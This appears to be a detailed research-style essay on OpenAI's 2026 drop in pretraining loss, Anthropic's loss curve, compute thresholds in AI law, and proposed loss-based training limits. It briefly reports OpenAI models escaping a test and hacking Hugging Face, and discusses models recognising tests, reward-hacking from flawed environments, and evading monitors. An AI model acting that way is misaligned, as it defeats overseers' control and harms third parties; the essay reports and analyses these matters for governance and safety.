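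Lifland and colleagues also run their detailed model and keep only the simulations that match METR's recent estimate for Anthropic, which they interpret as AI making progress 1.7 times as fast. This gives a median of February 2027, or somewhat later if the simulations must also match a slower pace in May 2026. Less than three months earlier, the probability of such a speed-up by November was below 4% in even the most aggressive version of the model. They say METR's report was the largest single reason for their new dates, so the forecast now depends heavily on that one redacted report.

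## The 2026 drop in OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published a chart of its models' pretraining loss by date. It resembles a scaling curve because it has loss on the vertical axis, as in the work of Hoffmann and colleagues, but the models differ in both recipe and compute. Loss barely changed between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025, then fell steeply. The drop could have come from larger runs, better recipes, AI help with research or a fault in the measurement, and these explanations lead to different forecasts for 2027.

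### Thirteen models and one set of code

Pachocki gave the losses of 13 models, ending with GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased internal model. OpenAI measured them all on the same code, taken from its own codebase and kept out of the training data. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. A loss of 0.99 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among about 2.7 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 0.76 to choosing among about 2.1.

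OpenAI had been testing its models on open mathematical problems for more than a year, according to 虎嗅网's Chinese news article *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026). When the loss reached about 0.76, solutions suddenly started to appear one after another in the company's internal chat.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted the losses, leaving out the internal model, with two straight lines that join in February 2026. The first line falls by 0.022 a year and the second by 0.156, about seven times as fast.

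The first line's slope of 0.022 a year averages an early drop and a long flat stretch. At that rate, the 0.08 drop between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would have taken more than three and a half years. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 then stayed at about 0.90, and only GPT-4.5, at 0.876, was clearly lower. Mowshowitz dates the new improvement to GPT-5.3, but notes that GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5. Most of the fall to 0.76 therefore happened within a few models, and the second line's slope depends heavily on them.

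### What steady growth would have done

If compute and algorithmic efficiency grow at constant rates, the reducible loss falls by the same fraction each year, so the yearly drop shrinks. OpenAI's yearly drop instead grew in 2026. Either its effective compute grew much faster that year than before, or the relation between loss and effective compute changed.

How much faster depends on the irreducible loss of this code, which nobody outside OpenAI knows. OpenAI may not know it either. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that Pachocki names the unknown irreducible loss as one of four problems with using loss as a shared measure.

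Suppose the floor is 0.50 and the exponent is 0.154, the value derived from the Chinchilla formula. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 then reduces the reducible loss from 0.41 to 0.26. The required increase in effective compute is

(0.41/0.26)^(1/0.154) ≈ 19

The table repeats the calculation for a lower and a higher floor. The third column shows what the loss would have been in autumn 2026, three and a half years after GPT-4, if effective compute had grown twelvefold a year, as in the earlier worked example. The last column shows the increase in effective compute needed to lower the loss from 0.76 to 0.69, the middle of a range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities.

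| Assumed floor | Effective compute needed, 0.91 to 0.76 | Loss in autumn 2026 with steady growth | Effective compute needed, 0.76 to 0.69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 6 times | 0.46 | 3 times |
| 0.50 | 19 times | 0.61 | 8 times |
| 0.65 | 270 times | 0.72 | 710 times |

The same drop in loss could thus mean a sixfold or a 270-fold increase in effective compute, so the chart alone cannot show how much OpenAI's inputs grew.

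On these assumptions, the flat period before the drop is more surprising than the drop itself. With any of the three floors, steady growth would have brought the loss below 0.76 by autumn 2026. The drop would then only partly make up for three slow years, leaving OpenAI behind the path that GPT-4 had suggested.

However, the exponent comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who used other data and a recipe from 2022. The constants in scaling laws vary with the recipe and the text, so OpenAI's private code may behave quite differently.

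GPT-4.5's loss is hard to reconcile with an exponent of 0.154. If GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's compute, as outsiders estimate, that exponent implies that it removed 30% of GPT-4's reducible loss. The loss actually fell from 0.91 to 0.876, which would be a 30% reduction only if the irreducible loss were about 0.80, and OpenAI has since reached a loss below 0.80. The exponent may be smaller on this code, GPT-4.5 may have done worse than its scaling curve implied, or the two losses may not be quite comparable.

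A smaller exponent would reverse the conclusion about a partial recovery. Matching GPT-4.5 would take an exponent between about 0.025 and 0.061, depending on which of the table's three floors is used. Twelvefold yearly growth would then have lowered the loss only to about 0.80 by autumn 2026, and OpenAI's loss was lower than that.

### Larger runs and delayed research

OpenAI may have trained much larger models in 2026. While its loss was flat, it had used better recipes partly to save money. GPT-4o, for example, had about the same loss as GPT-4 but was much cheaper to use, and a chart of loss doesn't show that kind of progress.

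With the borrowed exponent, going from GPT-4.5's loss to 0.76 takes about 4 times as much effective compute if the floor is 0.30, 11 times if it is 0.50, and 110 times if it is 0.65. By December 2025, the large Microsoft site described earlier could have supplied about 7 times GPT-4.5's estimated compute in about three months. A year and a half of recipe improvements, at threefold a year, would multiply effective compute by another 5. The combined increase is about 36 times, which is enough for any floor up to roughly 0.60. OpenAI would have needed unusually fast research only if the floor were higher than that.

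A return to larger models with less training text per parameter probably explains little of the drop. Patel and Han say that frontier models are trained on up to 100 times more text per parameter than the Chinchilla rule recommends, because small models are cheaper to run. At constant compute, a hundredfold increase means a tenth of the parameters and ten times the text. This would raise the reducible loss by only about 9% for a model with Chinchilla's compute budget, according to the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues. Less than twice the compute would make up for that.

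After a one-time jump in compute, the loss should fall more slowly as compute growth returns to its usual rate. If compute grows twelvefold a year, the loss would fall from 0.76 by about 0.15 in the next year with a floor of 0.30, by 0.08 with a floor of 0.50, and by 0.035 with a floor of 0.65. A fall of 0.15 would be almost as fast as the one in 2026, so another steep fall would not refute this explanation unless OpenAI also published its compute.

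gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, combines a jump in compute with delayed research. Greg Brockman had described Spud, an OpenAI model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw adds that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for the two years before, which gw treats as common knowledge. Once OpenAI had solved these problems, it could apply two years of ordinary human research and quickly use the larger clusters that had become available in the meantime.

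The timing fits reasonably well. gw infers from the labels on OpenAI's chart that five or six months passed between Spud and either GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model with the same base. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months, so OpenAI had time for a few runs of increasing size, possibly overlapping.

Delayed research could have a large effect on the loss. If recipes improved threefold a year from GPT-4's release to the end of 2025, they became about 20 times as efficient. Assuming a floor of 0.50 and an exponent of 0.154, using the latest recipe with GPT-4's compute budget would lower the loss from 0.91 to 0.76. Two years of research can therefore look like a sudden acceleration when a company applies it all to one generation of models.

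gw doesn't claim that this account is certainly true, but considers it the null hypothesis and criticises METR for leaving it out. It does seem the best starting point, since it explains both the flat stretch and the fall without requiring a new cause. Its weak point is that outsiders can't check Brockman's remark, which was also good publicity for a new model. If gw is right, the fall should slow in 2027 as OpenAI runs out of delayed improvements, even if its compute keeps growing at the usual rate.

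### Better data and help from AI

Some of the delayed research may have been on data. In small experiments, Patel and Han found that better data improved efficiency more than better models did, though they did not test synthetic data, which developers use widely.

Data matters more here because OpenAI measured its loss on code. Raschka cites the choice of how much code to include in the training mix as an example of the unglamorous work that may still improve pretraining. A larger share of code would lower the loss on OpenAI's codebase, but might make the model worse at predicting other text. If this change was a main cause of the 2026 drop, losses on novels or medical papers should have fallen less than the loss on code. Further gains would depend on finding or generating more good code.

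AI systems may also have helped improve the recipes. 虎嗅网 reports that one researcher who worked on the pretraining of GPT-6.2 Astra traced a key insight to discussions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and that another's idea for an algorithm worked well only after Codex suggested a change. In March 2026, OpenAI's agents, working without help, completed 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In October, they completed 46%.

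The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks there and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration in the company's models. But METR thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Its estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4-fold when it included models from other companies.

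AI assistance is a poor explanation for the start of OpenAI's drop. dprkay guesses that progress in pretraining algorithms takes three to six months longer to show up in models than progress in later training. For a model released in February 2026, OpenAI would have had to settle the recipe by autumn 2025 or earlier, and even in March 2026 its agents still failed at more than three-quarters of the two-to-four-hour tasks. The agents could have contributed much more to the recipe for GPT-6.2 Astra, so AI assistance may have prolonged a drop that began for other reasons.

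This explanation predicts that algorithmic efficiency will keep growing faster, because each better model can help develop the next recipe. The loss could still fall more slowly if it is nearing its floor. Testing the prediction would require comparing successive recipes at the same compute.

### The possibility of an artefact

Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's chart might be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz thinks this is possible but unlikely, and notes that OpenAI admits the set of held-out code is small.

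One possible source of error is the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. OpenAI used the cl100k tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and switched to o200k with GPT-4o. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published losses may not correct for this change. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary tends to produce fewer, longer tokens, which are harder to predict because each carries more information. If the new tokens were 3% longer on average, a model as good as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.94 instead of 0.91.

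An uncorrected change of this kind would hide some of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and make the flat stretch look flatter. It happened in 2024, so it could not cause a steep fall in 2026. A second tokenizer change could cause one if the new tokens were shorter. Larsen and colleagues also mention that a company might train its models on something other than next-token prediction, such as predicting several tokens at once. The loss could then change for reasons unrelated to the model's quality.

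With a small test set, a fairly trivial skill could also account for much of the fall in loss. When a model gives the correct token a probability of 1 in 22,000, the penalty is about 10. If one token in a hundred had such a penalty because of an odd naming convention, and newer models had learned the convention, the average loss would fall by about 0.1, which is two-thirds of the fall from 0.91 to 0.76.

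The dates can also distort the slope. METR plotted losses against release dates, but a company's delay between finishing a base model and releasing it can vary. If OpenAI shortened this delay from nine months to three during 2026, its later models would appear six months earlier than with the old delay, and the loss would seem to fall faster even if the base models had improved at a constant pace.

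The bend is nevertheless unlikely to be purely a measurement artefact. According to 虎嗅网, another OpenAI study found that models with lower pretraining loss are better at complex reasoning without writing out their steps. The mathematical results also point to a real improvement, although reinforcement learning contributed to them. A bend caused by the measurement should disappear if OpenAI tests the same models on other held-out text and reports the loss per byte.

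### Anthropic's curve

On 4 December 2026, four days after Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to publish its own losses, Kaplan published them. The curve runs from Claude 1 to Anthropic's latest internal models, and its lowest point is the most capable system the company uses internally.

Pretraining loss falls over time at both OpenAI and Anthropic, but each company had a period in which its base models hardly improved. Anthropic's three Claude Sonnet models with nearly identical losses came out between June 2024 and February 2025, in the middle of OpenAI's flat period, so OpenAI's difficulties with pretraining are unlikely to be the whole reason for that period. Both companies were getting large gains from later stages of training at the time.

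The flat parts may also contain fewer separate base models than they seem to. A company can release several products that share one base model, and their losses should then be nearly equal. Three such points provide no more evidence about progress in pretraining than one does.

The levels of the two curves cannot be compared because, as Faisal reports, each company uses its own data and its own units. Repetitive code is easier to predict than varied prose, so a lower loss may only mean easier test data. Units matter just as much. A loss of 0.76 per token, measured with natural logarithms, equals 1.10 bits per token, which is 0.27 bits per byte if tokens average four bytes and 0.37 if they average three. An Anthropic model with a lower reported loss than an OpenAI model could therefore be better, worse or equally good.

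It would be more useful to check whether Claude's loss began to fall faster around the same time as OpenAI's. METR's analysis covers only OpenAI because it appeared ten days before Kaplan's post. If gw is right, only OpenAI's loss should bend sharply in February 2026. If AI-assisted research was the main cause, Claude's loss should also have started to fall faster in 2026, because Anthropic's researchers relied heavily on AI too.

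According to Faisal, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish revealed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. That is less than half the estimate for GPT-4.5, and outsiders had assumed the runs were much larger. Better recipes must therefore have contributed a great deal to Anthropic's progress. Outside estimates of OpenAI's compute, including the ones used above, could be just as far off.

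### Extending the line to 2027

Pachocki said that models may gain further transformative abilities when their loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. He also said that pretraining research could conceivably see an avalanche of fundamental advances, similar to the one in mathematics, as soon as 2027.

When OpenAI's pretraining loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70 depends on which part of the trend one extends. If the loss was 0.76 in November 2026, then at METR's recent rate of decline of 0.156 a year, it would reach 0.70 about five months later and 0.68 about a month and a half after that, in spring 2027. At the earlier rate of 0.022 a year, it would reach 0.70 in 2029 and 0.68 in 2030.

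Neither straight line can continue indefinitely, because a loss cannot go below its floor. With a floor of 0.65, the steeper line would reach the floor in less than nine months. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year and the exponent is 0.154, however, the loss would take two years and eight months to reach 0.69 with that floor, ten months with a floor of 0.50, and five months with a floor of 0.30. Reaching the range in 2027 is therefore quite plausible, but the chart cannot establish that it will happen. OpenAI has better information than outsiders because its internal model already has a lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra.

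Predicting what will happen at that loss is harder. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI recognised 0.76 as an important level only after the mathematical results had arrived. Which level is important also depends on later training, since GPT-4o and o3 have the same loss but very different abilities. A company with weaker reinforcement learning might reach 0.76 without solving any famous problems. The range of 0.68 to 0.70 is therefore a guess based on one company's recent experience. 虎嗅网 also notes that today's tests might not cover the new abilities.

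Research on training recipes resembles mathematics in that both rely on chains of reasoning. A proof, like a computer program, fails if one important step is wrong, so small improvements can bring sudden success. But checking a proof is cheap, while testing a new recipe at a realistic scale takes a lot of compute. An AI system with many good ideas might have to wait for chips to test them.

By OpenAI's own figures, its agents are improving rapidly at research tasks, but there is no avalanche yet. The share of tasks they completed doubled in seven months, which is compatible with steady improvement. Progress in mathematics would also have looked unremarkable shortly before the results arrived, so the lack of an avalanche so far is weak evidence against Pachocki. His word "conceivably" seems about right for an avalanche in 2027.

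### The missing measurements

OpenAI could resolve most of the uncertainty with data that it probably already has:

- The training compute of each model, which Raschka asked for. If the models used far more compute from early 2026 on, larger runs would explain at least part of the drop.
- The losses of small and large runs that share one recipe, all measured on this code. They would give estimates of the exponent and the floor, which the calculations above had to assume.
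- The losses of old and new recipes at the same compute. A single large step in early 2026 would support gw, while gains that grew from one recipe to the next would fit better with increasing help from AI.
- Losses on several other kinds of text, in bits per byte, with the size of each test set and an estimate of the error. These would expose an artefact, and also a gain that came mostly from adding more code to the training data.
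- The date on which each base model finished training, and which models share a base.
- A record of which changes to the recipe came from AI systems, and how much each one improved efficiency. Researchers' recollections of helpful conversations with Codex can't provide this.

Testing every company's models on one shared dataset would also help. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could build such a dataset fairly easily. If the third party also adjusted for the companies' different tokenizers, OpenAI's and Anthropic's losses would be on one scale, and the dates of any bends would be easier to compare.

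## Legal and voluntary limits set in compute or loss

Laws on advanced AI mostly define which models they cover by training compute. Because training recipes keep improving, developers can train a more capable model every year without crossing a fixed threshold. In November 2026 Pachocki proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. Such limits would reflect improvements in pretraining recipes but not gains from reinforcement learning.

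### Thresholds in European and American law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk. The Commission can also change the threshold to reflect better algorithms or more efficient hardware.

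California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) sets the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. Some duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. From 2027 a state agency must recommend updates to the definitions every year, but only the legislature can make them. A December news article in Chinese, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reports that New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26. California was still implementing its law in November 2026. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices to affect AI governance in the rest of the United States and abroad.

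None of these thresholds forbids a training run. They only determine which developers have extra duties.

### What a fixed threshold covers after three years

If algorithmic efficiency grows h-fold a year, the compute needed for a result that once took C₀ is, after t years,

C(t) = C₀·h^(-t)

With h = 3, a capability that first took 10^25 FLOP takes about 4 × 10^23 FLOP three years later. By then, a developer who stays just below 10^25 can match a model that would have needed 2.7 × 10^26 with the old recipe. The table repeats the calculation for other estimates of recipe improvement.

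| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after three years, starting from 10^25 FLOP | Years until the requirement falls tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold (Gundlach and colleagues, compute frozen) | 2.4 × 10^24 | 4.9 |
| 1.9-fold (Patel and Han) | 1.5 × 10^24 | 3.6 |
| 3-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 3.7 × 10^23 | 2.1 |
| 10-fold (Ho's guess for all training stages) | 1 × 10^22 | 1.0 |

The calculation assumes a constant rate of improvement that applies equally at every scale. The threefold rate may be too high because some improvements depend on scale, or too low because it leaves out reinforcement learning. The calculation also assumes that a developer knows the best current recipe. Companies keep many of their methods secret, so a small company could need much more than 4 × 10^23 FLOP.

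McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models of 2026 took less compute than 10^26, which is the clearest evidence that a threshold at that level misses capable models. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports his clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov notes in a reply that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more, because McCandlish said only "most". But McCandlish's statement covers some models that advanced the frontier.

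OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. McCandlish also said that relying on 10^26 FLOPs alone had left this incident outside the rules, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the hack, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

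When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called the bill's threshold of 10^26 training operations a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that 10^25 FLOP is too low. In October he wrote about a draft federal bill with this threshold and attributed the bill to Anthropic. He said it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) also reports his arguments that the best models use about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times more, and that compliance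 costs would favour rich laboratories.

Sacks and Anthropic want the threshold to do different things. A threshold of 10^25 would have to fall to 4 × 10^23 in three years to keep covering the same capability, if training recipes become three times as efficient each year. It would have to rise to about 10^27 over the same period to keep covering only the largest runs, because frontier training compute grows fivefold a year. The two figures differ by a factor of more than 3,000, so no single number can serve both purposes for long.

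Sacks is probably right about the direction. If an H100 chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million. If chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold a year, the same run will cost about $2 million after five years, which many start-ups could afford. A revenue test like California's would exempt most of them without raising the compute threshold.

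### Why regulators use compute anyway

A developer can calculate a model's compute before training it, from the planned number of parameters and tokens, but can measure its abilities only later, when it may already be dangerous. Large runs also need thousands of chips, which are hard to hide, and the cost of these runs keeps most universities and small firms below the threshold. Defenders of the threshold therefore see compute as a simple first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. This defence works better for the European law, because the Commission can add a dangerous model that is below the threshold.

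机器之心 reports that Kaplan considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, since companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. But he thinks a company might be able to stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single run. McCandlish wants regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI speeds up research, as well as the size of a run.

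Falling compute requirements are a more serious problem for international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters of chips. backslashN gives the example of Plan A, a proposal to make better recipes public on the assumption that inspectors could monitor every cluster big enough to use them. If a frontier model needs less than 10^26 FLOP, smaller clusters become dangerous sooner. Nesov replies that this depends on the capability in question. He guesses that Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train and that newer recipes are three times as efficient, in which case matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP.

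### A limit that tightens by itself

Pachocki's proposal appeared in the post that published OpenAI's losses. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage. Developers would commit to "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. One example of a milestone is a successor to today's monitoring of a model's written reasoning. The first limit would lead to others. Pachocki did not say who would judge compliance, and several OpenAI employees soon stressed that the proposal was not yet a specific rule.

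The scaling law from the first section shows how a loss limit differs from a compute limit. Suppose a recipe improves h-fold a year and companies agree not to go below a loss of L*. The most compute they may then use in year t is

C_max(t) = (A/(L* - E))^(1/a)·h^(-t)

If today's recipe reaches a loss limit at 10^26 FLOP and next year's is three times as efficient, next year's run must stop at 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Nobody has to estimate h or amend the rule, and the limit works even if the new recipe has a different exponent. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who, speaking personally, considers loss a much better basis than compute for this reason.

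Pachocki also values loss because it summarises broad ability in one number, does not saturate the way benchmarks do, and is available before reinforcement learning begins. Loss may therefore warn of abilities that nobody has tested for. Altman endorsed the idea, and Cotra called loss a natural measure to limit.

Larsen and colleagues, who belong to the AI Futures Project, list four difficulties that Pachocki named himself:

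- Losses are hard to compare across companies.
- A loss does not correspond to any particular dangerous ability that evaluators could test and act on.
- Progress outside pretraining does not show up in it.
- Nobody knows the floor.

The first difficulty is that different companies' published losses aren't directly comparable. Anthropic's first Claude model, from March 2023, had a loss of 0.313 on the company's own data, while OpenAI's best internal model of November 2026 had a loss of 0.732 on OpenAI's data. A ban on models with a loss below 0.70 would have stopped Anthropic before it released anything, but allowed OpenAI's model. Davidmanheim attributes part of the gap to Anthropic's shorter tokens.

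Mowshowitz does not mind if different companies' loss figures can't be compared at first, because he cares most about how each company's loss changes from model to model. Those changes would be enough for each company to limit itself, but companies would need a shared dataset to show that their limits were equally strict.

The second and fourth difficulties make it hard to choose a level. Because the floor is unknown, a limit of 0.69 could take effect within months or not for years. Larsen and colleagues are not very worried about this, because they want companies to slow down immediately, whatever the exact level.

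### How much progress a loss limit would leave

Ivanov tried to measure the third difficulty. He collected 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, for which both an ECI score and the base model were available. They had between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters. He measured the base models' losses on web text, code and other material written after the models' training data ended, and corrected for differences in tokens. He then fitted a linear formula:

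ECI = c₀ + c₁·(loss of the base model) + c₂·(release date)

The coefficient c₂ is the yearly rise in scores among models with equal losses, estimated at 6.9 points (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, and 6.9 is 52% of that, the figure reported earlier. The formula explained 90% of the variation in scores. The result hardly depended on the kind of text Ivanov used, which somewhat eases the concern that OpenAI measured its losses only on code.

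If the estimate applied to the leading companies, a cap on loss could at most roughly halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is far from sure that it does, especially if a cap left later training and longer reasoning as the only ways to improve. Companies would then move people and chips into those methods, which could make progress faster than he estimates. Progress could also be slower, because a better base model can raise the limit of what reinforcement learning can achieve, and because frontier companies, unlike open-weight developers, can't learn from the outputs of stronger models. The estimate is based on only 19 models, so it is best treated as a rough sign that a cap would slow progress without stopping it.

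Larsen and colleagues think existing base models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. Such a system could probably build even smarter ones despite the cap.

### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss does not capture gains from reinforcement learning, so a limit on it could stop the wrong model. A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have forbidden GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. 机器之心 also reports METR's related finding that, since early 2026, improvement in OpenAI's ECI scores has not sped up nearly as much as improvement in its loss.

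The second objection is that companies could make their losses look worse while giving up almost nothing. They could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, add another training objective, or let the format of the test data diverge from that of the training data. The model might be just as good after reinforcement learning, and customers do not pay for a low pretraining loss. By contrast, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about it to lower its ECI score.

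In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model never writes the letter Z. It assigns Z a probability of zero, and since -ln(0) is infinite, one Z in the test text makes its average loss infinite, though the model could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily notice this trick, but to find subtler ones they might have to read the training code and data, or briefly train the model further to bring out hidden ability. Even then, it may be unclear whether a company changed its objective to evade the limit or to build a better model. Davidmanheim still thinks loss is harder to game than most plausible alternatives.

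Kaplan's third objection is about safety. If companies could not improve their base models, they would apply more reinforcement learning to smaller ones. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and a flaw in how one of them gives rewards can teach a model to chase scores or misbehave in other ways. Kaplan supports this with an automated audit of four Claude models that went through post-training together. A lower score means less misaligned behaviour:

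| Model, from weakest base to strongest | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Kaplan describes this evidence as preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognising tests, so it may have behaved better only because it recognised this one. The comparison also omits the case he fears, a small base model with unusually heavy reinforcement learning. Stronger base models carry a risk too, because they can do more reasoning without writing it down. Kaplan concedes this but expects the models that monitor them to improve as well. His objection is a good reason not to limit pretraining alone, though the audit only weakly supports it.

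### Combining several measures

Mowshowitz had complained that Anthropic preferred tests of capability without naming a concrete measure. Four days later, Kaplan proposed some. He would keep loss as an early warning and add the ECI or a similar index, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research and how involved humans remain. He also proposed that outside evaluators with access like an employee's test internal models before release.

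A limit on the index would include gains from reinforcement learning and would currently bind Anthropic first. On Anthropic's own version of the index, its best internal model was about 10 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra in November, though the company tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's model in its public one. The weakness of such a limit is that nobody knows a model's score until the model exists, whereas loss at least gives a warning before the later stages of training.

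*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that includes risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from completely taking over its own development, and a general slowing of the frontier. Amodei has also suggested that companies wait some days before using a new internal model for capabilities research.

### Progress that piles up under a cap

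A cap on loss stops companies from using better recipes in large pretraining runs, but not from looking for them. Larsen and colleagues call the resulting stock of unused improvements an overhang. Someone could steal or leak the recipes, and a company that left the agreement could catch up very quickly.

Suppose that companies cap loss at 0.76 for one year, that the scaling curve has a floor of 0.50 and an exponent of 0.154, and that chips and recipes keep improving as in the earlier worked example. When the cap ends, a company has twelve times the effective compute it had when the cap began. Its next full-sized run lowers the loss to about 0.68 in a single step, so nobody can study the models that would have come in between. If the agreement had also stopped recipes from improving, the fourfold growth in compute would lower the loss only to 0.71.

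Zach Stein-Perlman, a commenter on Davidmanheim's post, regards this as a basic flaw in any limit on the models a company may train. He prefers caps on compute, followed by delays in deployment, and argues that an agreement must restrain AI research as a whole. Larsen and colleagues reply that nearly every method of slowing down builds up capacity that can be used later. If companies move chips away from capabilities research, they can later move them back, and if they delay using a finished model, its abilities are available as soon as the delay ends. A loss cap builds up less of this capacity than a cap on general capability would, because it lets later training continue.

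They therefore support even the simple form of Pachocki's proposal, though they prefer other proposals. An overhang makes a cap harmful only if the later burst of progress reduces safety by more than the delay improved it, and companies might lift the cap gradually or never. They would support the proposal much more strongly if it also limited research on pretraining recipes. Compliance with that limit would be harder to check than a model's loss, since a new recipe can begin as a small experiment or an idea in a conversation.

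Much less effective compute accumulates during a short delay than during a long one. According to 机器之心, Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, it grows by only about a third in six weeks.
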